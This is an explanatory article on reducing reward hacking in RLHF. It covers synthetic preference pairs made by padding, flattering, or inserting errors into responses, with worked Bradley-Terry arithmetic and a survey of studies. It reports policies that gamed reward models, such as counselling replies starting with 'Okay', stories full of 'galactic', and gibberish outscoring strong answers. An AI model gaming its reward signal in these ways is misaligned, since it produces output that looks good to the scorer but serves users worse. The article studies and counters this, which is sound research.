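# Synthetic preference pairs made by corrupting or editing model responses

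## Reward models, their exploits, and labels made by editing

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which serves as a proxy for the response's quality. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that makes the language model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring responses and less likely to produce low-scoring ones. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers have largely moved to automatic checks. No such check exists for open-ended work such as counselling or fiction. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, argue that reward models learned from human preferences remain useful for such work because they can capture qualities that are hard to write down.

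The policy can often raise its score without writing a better response, for instance by padding or flattery. Such methods are called exploits. One remedy researchers have tried needs no new human judgements. They change one thing about an existing response and use that change to decide which version the reward model should score higher. How a reward model learns helps explain why this might work and why it might fail.

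### From preference pairs to scores

To produce training data for a reward model, a human labeller reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The dataset records the better response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and together they make a preference pair. Developers build the reward model from a copy of an existing language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design, in which developers replace the final layers, which normally produce the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number.

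Training then needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. The usual rule goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the logistic function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a labeller would pick A is σ(1), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

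Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices probable, by lowering the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

The loss does not account for why a response was chosen. If the chosen responses in a dataset are on the whole more accurate and also longer, a reward model can lower its loss by tracking accuracy, length, or a mixture of the two. Accuracy is a quality feature because it makes a response better for its prompt, while length is a spurious feature, one that correlates with preferred responses in the data without making them better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking (the use of exploits) to the standard objective, which does not require a model to distinguish quality features from spurious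 ones.

### How the score steers a policy

The simplest use of the score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

In the variant of reinforcement learning that Baldo and colleagues use, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the differences are −2, −1, 0 and +3. The algorithm then updates the policy to make the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely. Over many prompts, the policy becomes more likely to produce whatever features the high-scoring responses tend to share, whether or not those features are why the responses deserved high scores.

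Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

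In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. When they optimised policies against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern called overoptimisation.

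For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training earlier. DPO also overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same family fits the win rates of policies trained by DPO and related methods.

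Baldo and colleagues recently trained a counselling policy for 200 steps against a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward score kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on fiction, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". A single "Okay" is harmless, and a list of known exploits would probably not have included "galactic".

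A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began, and its scores are most reliable on responses like those. Optimisation moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses, where the reward model has to extrapolate and scores some responses too low and others too high. Training reinforces the overrated responses and drops the underrated ones, so the policy drifts towards responses whose scores are wrongly high. A reward model can therefore do well on a fixed set of test responses and badly on the output of the policy trained with it.

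*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labelled responses from the starting policy may lead to the wrong reward model for the later one. No reward model matches human preferences everywhere, so the best fit to one set of responses is generally not the best fit to another. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that random strings scored low, so strangeness alone does not earn a high score, but that optimisation found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model placed above answers by GPT-5.

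### The price of fresh labels

Having people compare the new responses solves the problem for a while. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updated a social chatbot over 15 versions, collecting new human comparisons along the way. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with labellers on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch, but on only 56 to 58% in the next three batches, where guessing gives 50%. Each time the team added a batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to between 72 and 74%. Some of the drop between batches may reflect changes in users and in the product, since the data came from a live service, but in either case the older labels were no longer enough to keep the reward model accurate.

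The twelfth of those versions also shows the harm overoptimisation does in production. The reward model preferred this version's responses to the comparison model's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a live test with users. Although engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, Meta was trying to raise it.

Keeping a reward model up to date as the policy improves takes a lot of labour. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and as the policy improved, labellers more often reported that they could hardly tell the two responses apart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with new annotations.

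Collecting more comparisons also helps little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons while staying within a KL distance of K from its starting point. The gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%, and only if K grows to match. The law closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model instead of people.

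### An edit that carries its own label

Making pairs by editing is attractive because nobody has to compare the two responses to label them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a question about the health effects of regular exercise. The base response is ten words long: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The padded version lists the same three benefits in 41 words, using phrases such as "enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". To correct a reward model that favours length, the researchers add the padded version to the training data as the rejected response. They know which response to reject because the edit was meant to make the response longer without making it more useful.

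The two responses form an edited pair, and the edit can carry any of three labels.

- **Worse.** The edit damages the response, say by inserting a false date. The original is the chosen response and the corrupted response is the rejected one.
- **Better.** The edit repairs a fault, for example by supplying a missing step in an explanation. The edited version is the chosen response.
- **Equally good.** The edit changes something that should not matter, such as the wording. Training then aims at a preference probability of 0.5, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means equal scores. This is a tie pair.

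Srivastava and colleagues use all three labels in one training set, but they make ties differently, by pairing two existing answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answer is useful.

Choosing the label takes judgement. A padded response could reasonably be labelled worse, because it wastes the reader's time, or equally good, because it says the same thing. Labelling it worse trains the reward model to penalise padding, while labelling it equally good trains the model to ignore padding. If every long response in the edited pairs is a rejected one, the model may overcorrect and penalise length itself, which would lower the scores of thorough answers as well as padded ones.

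The label also depends on what the editor meant to do, which can differ from what the edit does. For example, the padded exercise answer mentions aerobic training, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, none of which appear in the short version, so the two differ in information and vocabulary as well as length. A reader who wanted practical advice might even prefer the padded answer.

### What the general benchmarks measure

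Three public benchmarks recur in the experiments on edited pairs, and their percentages are not comparable with one another.

RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response and counts a win when the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing would win 50% of the time. Its main sections cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues built it around pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in the code, because annotator disagreement limits accuracy on older test sets of human choices to 60 to 70%.

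*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so chance is 25%. In the sixth, Ties, questions such as "Name a colour of the rainbow" have several correct answers, and the reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the correct ones. Some of the wrong answers in the factuality domain came from a language model instructed to make subtle mistakes, so they resemble the training data of a reward model trained on inserted errors.

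RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N selection better than they predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 could train similarly good policies, and that high scorers often did poorly when they came from a different base model than the policy. Neither RewardBench 2 nor reWordBench, which tests whether scores survive harmless rewording, tests a reward model against a policy that is learning to exploit it.

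AlpacaEval evaluates the finished policy by having a GPT-4 model compare its answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate, where 50% means the policy is level with the baseline, not that it is guessing. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression with a term for the difference in length and then sets that term to zero, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that it can misjudge a model that lacks either, and a policy trained hard against padding may lack long ones.

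## How an edited pair changes what the reward model learns

A reward model with only two features is enough to show why the label on an edited pair matters so much. Suppose the score is

r = a·quality + b·length

with quality and length in arbitrary units. Training sets the weights a and b. Since length is a spurious feature here, b should end up at zero.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a pair affects training only through its difference vector, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. If the preferred response is one unit better and one unit longer, the vector is (1, 1) and the score gap is a + b, where a and b are the reward model's weights on quality and length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification to analyse DPO, whose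 loss has the same form.

### Why natural pairs leave length in the reward

Suppose that in every natural pair the better answer is also the longer one, so that every difference vector is (1, 1). Weights of a = b = 1 give a score gap of 2 and a predicted preference of 0.88. A model that scores only quality (a = 2, b = 0) and one that scores only length (a = 0, b = 2) make the same predictions on these pairs, so adding more (1, 1) pairs can't distinguish between them.

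Real data are less extreme. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite a count in which the longer response was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Even a mild imbalance teaches the reward model to give some weight to length. Suppose the better response is always chosen, and is one unit longer in 60% of pairs and one unit shorter in 40%. With the quality weight a held at 1, the loss is lowest when the length weight b is about 0.28. Using ten times as many pairs with the same mix would not change that value.

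Moya and colleagues prove that, when score differences are small, a spurious feature gains weight in the reward model if preferred responses have more of it on average. The feature can also gain positive or negative weight when the average difference is zero but the feature varies with quality from pair to pair. Both effects come from the distribution of the pairs, so more data from the same source does not remove them.

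### The push from each kind of pair

Training moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss. For a pair with difference vector d and score gap m, the step is proportional to

push = (1 − σ(m)) · d

The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong choice, so a pair it already ranks correctly with confidence barely changes the weights. At a = b = 1, a natural pair has a gap of 2 and raises each weight by 0.12.

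The next pair is a clean answer preferred over a padded copy of itself. Quality is equal and the preferred response is one unit shorter, so the vector is (0, −1) and the gap is −b, or −1. The model gives the padded version a 73% chance of being better. The pair therefore pushes b down with a force of 0.73 and does not change a.

A pair that prefers a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length has the vector (1, 0). It raises a by 0.27 and has no direct effect on b.

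A tie between a short and a long answer of equal quality has the vector (0, 1) and a target probability of 0.5. One way to train on it is to count each response as the winner half the time. The two pushes partly cancel, leaving 0.5 − σ(b), which is −0.23 at b = 1. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of this push as ½·tanh(m/2), which never exceeds one half.

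The pushes on b change as b changes. With a fixed at 1 they are:

| Pair | Difference (quality, length) | Push at b = 1 | Push at b = 0 | Push at b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: better and longer | (1, 1) | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.50 |
| Clean over padded | (0, −1) | −0.73 | −0.50 | −0.27 |
| Correct over wrong, equal length | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, short and long | (0, 1) | −0.23 | 0 | +0.23 |

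The middle column shows why the model overcorrects. At b = 0, length does not affect the reward, which was the aim, and the tie exerts no force on b. The padded pair still pushes b down with a force of 0.5, because the shorter response is labeled the winner but the model gives it only a 50% chance of winning. So b becomes negative. Below zero, the tie pushes b back up, while the padded pair keeps pushing it down more weakly.

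Length-matched errors instead increase the quality weight a, which reduces the influence of length without removing it. When a and the length weight b are both 1, a response needs more than one unit of padding to make up for one unit of quality. When a = 4 and b = 1, it needs more than four.

### How many of each

Natural pairs counteract the fall in b because the longer response is preferred in each of them. At a = b = 1, about six natural pairs are needed to offset one padded pair, but only two to offset a tie.

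This resistance fades as training goes on. Natural pairs also raise a, and once a is large the model ranks them correctly without using length. With one padded pair for every natural pair, the pushes on b balance at b = −a/2. A reward model with those weights would reject an answer that is one unit better if it is more than two units longer. A smaller share of padded pairs only delays the problem. With ten natural pairs to each padded one, b still turns negative once a passes 2.9. Developers usually stop training long before the weights settle, so the proportion of padded pairs and the duration of training both matter.

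Labellers may also simply like long answers. Take 100 natural pairs in which the two responses are equally good and labellers chose the longer one 73 times. On these pairs alone the best-fitting b is the logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. Adding edited pairs with the same difference in length changes the odds:

| Edited pairs added | b if the longer response always loses | b if every pair is a tie |
|---|---|---|
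| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 46 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 100 | −0.55 | 0.47 |
| 200 | −1.13 | 0.31 |
| 400 | −1.77 | 0.18 |

Padded rejects work fast, but they reach the target only at one specific number of pairs, 46 in this example. A developer would have to know how strong the labellers' bias was to begin with to calculate that number. Ties work slowly but cannot overshoot. A padded pair is in effect a tie that is always labelled in the same direction, so the same arithmetic shows why Moya and colleagues assign the winner of each tie at random and warn that labelling ties in only one direction "injects bias".

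They also derive how much ties shrink a spurious weight. If α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training mix, λ the mean squared difference in the spurious feature among ordinary pairs, and s the same quantity among ties, then

new weight / old weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

If there are as many ties as ordinary pairs, with equal differences in length, the weight on length falls to at most half, close to the 0.47 in the table. The formula is exact only for small score gaps. If the ties have five times the mean squared difference in length, the bound drops to a sixth, so a few ties between very short and very long responses can reduce the weight as much as many ties with smaller length differences. A tie's effect also depends on the current score gap, and a tie between two responses that the model already scores alike has no effect. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore keeps the ties with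 the largest score gaps, and gets comparable reductions from fewer ties than random selection needs.

Real reward models are neural networks, which don't have separate parameters for quality and length. In a test closer to practice, Moya and colleagues trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees correlated with the better hotel in the training data. Ordinary preference training reached 92% accuracy on similar data but only 64% when the researchers reversed the correlation. Adding ties raised the 64% to 87% without reducing accuracy on the original data. The mechanism therefore holds outside the linear model, although the researchers had built the hotels so that they knew exactly which features should count, which nobody knows for ordinary preference data.

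### Overcorrection in practice

Some reward models in use overcorrect for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on grade-school maths problems. For each problem they took a wrong answer, a concise correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer averaging 477. A model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. An older model, built on DeBERTa, was much more likely to prefer the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models were more likely to prefer it when it was concise, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

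The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues attribute the length penalty to this curation. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the models without it. The penalty also does not apply everywhere. In one of the overcorrected models, scores on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2 still had a correlation of 0.27 with length. A single weight b cannot represent a reward model that penalises padding in a maths solution while its scores rise with length elsewhere.

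*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues. Balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the correlation between reward and length, as did a design with a separate output for length. But both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. In the terms of the model, some of what looked like b was really a, because the extra length in those responses was content that people wanted.

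A loss of accuracy does not by itself indicate overcorrection, however, because a model that had been getting some pairs right by favouring longer answers will lose some of them once it stops. Wang and colleagues reweighted the existing training pairs without adding any edited ones. They tested the model on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell by 14.0 points, to 73.6%, where the right answer was. The gap between the two conditions shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model still favoured elaborate answers. Overcorrection would have reversed the gap, as it did in the maths experiment.

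### Where the idea came from

The technique predates its use on reward models. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied it to text classification, where a model assigns a label to one document. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per rewrite to turn negative film reviews positive or positive ones negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes.

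A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews classified 80% of other originals correctly but only 51% of rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned, for example, that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The workers had no reason to change such words, so each "horror" review now had a negative and a positive version, and the word no longer predicted the rating in the combined data. Trained on both sets, the classifier scored 84% on originals and 87% on rewrites. Doubling the number of original reviews instead raised accuracy on rewrites to only 54%. The combined data also helped on most of the outside tests, raising the same classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 82% to 88%.

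Part of this success does not carry over to preference pairs. A classifier trains on the two versions of a "horror" review as separate examples with opposite labels, which pull the weight on "horror" in opposite directions until it is near zero. A reward model compares the two versions directly, so anything they share cancels out of the difference vector, which is why the table of pushes has zeros for length-matched errors. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that, in a linear classification model, changing the sentiment and leaving the genre alone is enough to neutralise genre, provided that the edits cover every quality feature. In a reward model, inserting errors and leaving the length alone gives the length weight b no direct push. To reduce an existing preference for length, a developer also needs pairs that differ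 in length.

### An edit as an intervention

Causal inference explains more generally why edits help. Length and quality go together in natural responses partly because they have common causes, such as the effort that went into the answer. Comparing natural responses shows only that the two are associated. An edit is an intervention that sets one feature and holds the other fixed, so the common cause no longer links them.

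Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, note that content and length tend to rise together in natural responses, so choosing a longer one usually changes the content too. Editing can change one while keeping the other fixed, producing a response that a language model would rarely have written unprompted. They use edits that change length with the content fixed and edits that change content with the length fixed. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023), which deals with images, finds that intervening on either of two dependent features is in principle enough to break the dependence between them.

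The causal view also helps explain why reward models rely on length. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model that predicts an outcome from two correlated features, only one of which causes it. If both features are measured exactly, all the weight goes on the cause. If the cause is measured with noise, some of the weight moves to the other feature. With every coefficient and variance in the paper's formula set to 1, the weight on the cause falls from 1 to 0.6 and the weight on the other feature rises from 0 to 0.2. A reward model is in a similar position, because length is easy to measure and accuracy is hard to judge. The DeBERTa model fits this account. It did no better than chance at the maths when right and wrong answers had their original lengths, so length was the main signal it could use.

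All of this assumes that the edit changes only one feature. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) show how easily an edit can change others too. They wanted to predict diagnoses from hospital notes without relying on the doctor's writing style, which can be correlated with the diagnosis because some doctors mostly see patients with certain conditions. Their remedy is to rewrite each note in the style of other doctors. But suppose one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A program imitating that doctor's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and add an invented one to the note of a patient whose blood pressure was never taken.

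## Producing and checking the edits

To make edited pairs, a developer picks a source response, decides what to change, makes the change, checks the result, throws out faulty or uninformative pairs, and mixes the rest with natural ones. Checking matters because an editor can easily change more than the developer asked for, as the rewritten hospital notes show.

### One answer, five edits

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at 2,000 metres, and the policy answers correctly: "Water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, because air pressure is lower there than at sea level." Five edits to this answer produce five pairs, each made up of the original and one edited version.

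| Edit | Edited response | Label of the edited response |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | "At an elevation of 2,000 metres above sea level, water boils at about 93 °C. In other words, water at that elevation starts to boil once it reaches about 93 °C. The reason is that air pressure at 2,000 metres is lower than air pressure at sea level." | Worse |
| Flattery | "What a brilliant question! Water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres, because air pressure is lower there than at sea level." | Worse |
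| Wrong figure | "Water boils at about 97 °C at 2,000 metres, because air pressure is lower there than at sea level." | Worse |
| Irrelevant paragraph | The original answer, followed by: "Copper conducts electricity well, so electricians use it for household wiring. It also resists corrosion." | Worse |
| Paraphrase | "At 2,000 metres the air pressure is lower than at sea level, so water comes to the boil at roughly 93 °C." | Equally good |

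Each label is reasonable, but three of the four rejected versions are longer than the original and none is shorter. Together they lower the weight on length, even though only the padding edit was about length. The next section covers remedies such as sorting pairs into length bins.

Both sides of these pairs come from one answer, but Bharadwaj and colleagues start with two different answers, taken from a natural pair in an existing preference dataset. To build pairs that discourage jargon, they have GPT-4o find pairs in which neither response contains any, then rewrite the rejected response to add some. They leave the chosen response unchanged.

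In the two-feature model, padding the worse of two answers gives a vector of about (1, −1), because the chosen response is one unit better and one unit shorter. When the length weight b has reached zero and the quality weight a is still 1, this pair pushes b down with a force of 0.27, compared with 0.50 for a clean answer over a padded copy of itself. The push is weaker because the model can already rank the pair by quality. Such pairs should overcorrect more slowly, but they give weaker evidence about the edit because the rejected response was already worse before it was padded.

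### Rules and rewriting models

Corrupting responses with a fixed rule takes the least compute, because no model has to write anything. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, build all their preference pairs with three rules, each used for a third of the pairs. They cut a sentence off at half its length, shuffle the order of the sentences, or substitute text from another example. The undamaged text is always the chosen response.

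None of these rules works well on the boiling-point answer. Cut in half, it reads "Water boils at about 93 °C at 2,000 metres", which still answers the question and which some readers would prefer. Shuffling does nothing to a single sentence. An answer about copper wiring is clearly worse, but a reward model built on a capable language model will probably rank that pair correctly already. If the score gap is 4, the factor 1 − σ(4) is only 0.02, so training on the pair barely changes the model. Haque and colleagues' models, which have only 70 to 410 million parameters, may learn more from crude damage.

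Rules can also be more careful. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips headings, bullet points, filler and flattering phrases from chosen responses, with separate rules for mathematics and code that leave equations and working code alone. Adding these specialised rules to the general ones raised its reward model's score on RM-Bench from 71.5 to 73.1. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents, uses rules to drop one of the user's constraints, introduce a budget error, or blindly repeat a failed tool call. These failures are realistic, and a developer can reproduce them exactly.

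Rules work poorly when the edit has to change what a text means. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a paper on sentiment classification, one comparison method is meant to reverse a review's sentiment by swapping words for their antonyms. In one favourable review, it changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" in the sentence "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", and the review stayed favourable. Howard and colleagues instead used a language model trained on text of the opposite sentiment to write a new sentence around the original's content words. Classifiers trained on these looser rewrites matched or beat those trained on automatic word swaps on every test set.

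Loose rewriting is riskier for a reward model, because every difference between the two responses enters the difference vector. Developers therefore ask for small changes. For length, Bharadwaj and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to make the response longer "but change *nothing* else", though their instructions for jargon and vagueness have no such clause.

Rewriting models don't fully follow instructions. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a quality feature can also change spurious ones. The choice of rewriter also matters somewhat. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, the RewardBench accuracy of one of their reward models fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, still well above the roughly 81% it reached without any edited pairs.

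### Rewriting and rewriting back

GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the original answer has typos and the padded version has none, the pair differs in spelling as well as length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. To measure how length affects a reward model, they would have GPT-4o lengthen a short response and then shorten the result:

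effect of length = r(lengthened version) − r(lengthened version, shortened again)

The comparison leaves out the original and uses only the two versions rewritten by GPT-4o, so the model's tendency to correct typos and tidy the format no longer makes them differ. If the original is already long, GPT-4o shortens it first and then lengthens it again. The estimate is the average over many responses.

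To test the method on a feature with a known effect, the researchers chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and added typos only to reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, so comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites showed no effect. Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew with the number of typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

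Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the feature under study without interacting with it. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because lengthening tends to add facts and shortening tends to remove them. If GPT-4o shortened the padded answer to "Water boils at about 93 °C", the answer would lose its explanation, so the two versions would differ in content as well as length.

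The method was designed for measurement, but double rewrites could also produce training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues use them only to test their reward models. In their training pairs, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response once and leaves the chosen one unchanged, so a reward model could lower its loss by giving lower scores to text in GPT-4o's style. A later section describes tests for this.

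### Checking the edit and checking the label

Some checks don't require a second model. Liu and colleagues discard an edited response if it shares too few words with the original. The minimum is 55% for general text, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Edited mathematics and code must also keep every number from the original.

The boiling-point answer shows why word overlap is not enough to check an edit. The version with the wrong figure keeps 18 of the original 19 words (95%), while the correct paraphrase keeps 15 (79%), so the wrong answer scores as closer to the original. Checking the numbers would catch the change from 93 to 97, but not a change from "lower" to "higher" air pressure.

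After inserting an error, developers need to confirm that the edited response is wrong. They commonly show a second language model the question and both versions. That model can miss errors too, especially if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the editor. If neither model can give the correct boiling point of water at 2,000 metres, the editor might "correct" the answer to a wrong figure and the second model would approve it.

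Asking the verifier which response is better lets its biases affect the check. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language model judges preferred the more flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while the majority of human raters preferred it in about half. A verifier with the models' preferences would reject most of the flattery pairs. A narrower question, such as whether the edited version contains praise that the original lacks, avoids this problem but only establishes that the edit took place.

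The label can still be wrong after a successful edit. Most human raters preferred the lengthened version in 34% of the length pairs and the technical version in 21% of the jargon pairs. A developer who labels every such edit "worse" therefore contradicts the majority in those cases. That may be justified for flattery, where the developer wants to change the policy's behavior even if users enjoy it, but no verifier can determine whether it is.

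Double rewriting can also check a whole batch of pairs, although it can't identify the faulty ones. If the rewriter changes only the intended feature, responses rewritten to change that feature and then rewritten again to restore it should score much like the originals. When Reber and colleagues did this with sentiment, the scores shifted visibly, which showed that GPT-4o had changed other things too.

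### Keeping the pairs that a baseline finds hard

Srivastava and colleagues generate far more pairs than they use. They start with about 60,000 natural pairs and have Gemini identify five quality features. Gemini then degrades chosen responses and improves rejected ones, one feature at a time, which yields about ten candidate pairs for every natural pair. Ties add about one more. After verification and filtering, the final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so fewer than a quarter of the candidates are kept.

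The filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the natural pairs. It keeps a candidate pair if the baseline's predicted probability differs from the target by more than 0.2. That means a probability below 0.8 for the correct choice when one response is better, or a probability outside 0.3 to 0.7 when the two are tied. For example, the filter keeps a pair if the baseline gives the correct boiling point a 0.6 probability of beating the wrong one. Little is lost when it drops a pair in which the baseline gives the correct answer a 0.98 probability of beating an answer about copper.

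But the filter also tends to keep mislabelled pairs. When an edit fails and the label is wrong, a good baseline's prediction will differ from the label, so the pair will pass the filter as informative. Suppose 5% of the candidate pairs are mislabelled, and the filter keeps all of those but only 20% of the correctly labelled ones. Mislabelled pairs would then make up 21% of the remaining data. This makes it important to verify the pairs before filtering them, as Srivastava and colleagues do.

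The filter can also bias the data. Suppose the baseline weights quality and length equally (a = b = 1) and the better response is one unit higher in quality. If it is also one unit longer, the baseline gives it an 88% chance of being preferred and the filter drops the pair, but if it is one unit shorter, the chance is 50% and the filter keeps the pair. A balanced set of edits becomes one in which the better response is usually shorter. This helps correct a preference for length but makes overcorrection more likely.

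A single round of filtering also assumes that the baseline's weak points remain the relevant ones. Liu and colleagues have evidence that these change during training. They strip the surface features from a chosen response and measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. They use the edited response only for this measurement and train on the original pair, which gets less weight the more the lead changes, down to a minimum of a tenth. Computing these weights once, before training began, lowered the score on RM-Bench from 69.0 to 66.4, while recomputing them throughout training raised it to 73.1.

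They also tried adding the edited responses to the training data, each paired with the original rejected response. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 when the edited pairs were given more weight. Adding more edited pairs can therefore make a reward model worse. But these pairs teach the model to keep its preference after the formatting is removed, rather than to prefer a clean answer to a padded one, so the result is not evidence against edited pairs in general.

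### Mixing with natural pairs

The mix of natural and edited pairs depends on whether the developer trains a reward model from scratch or adjusts a finished one. Srivastava and colleagues train on both kinds together. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tune finished reward models on only 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per feature. For formatting and jargon, they add 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, to keep the training data close to ordinary use. For length, vagueness and flattery, they add no natural pairs to limit the correction.

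### Old responses and fresh ones

In the boiling-point example, the developer edited an answer written by the policy. In the leading studies, Bharadwaj and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues instead edit responses from existing preference datasets. This is convenient because the responses already come with natural pairs to mix in, and every team can work from the same data.

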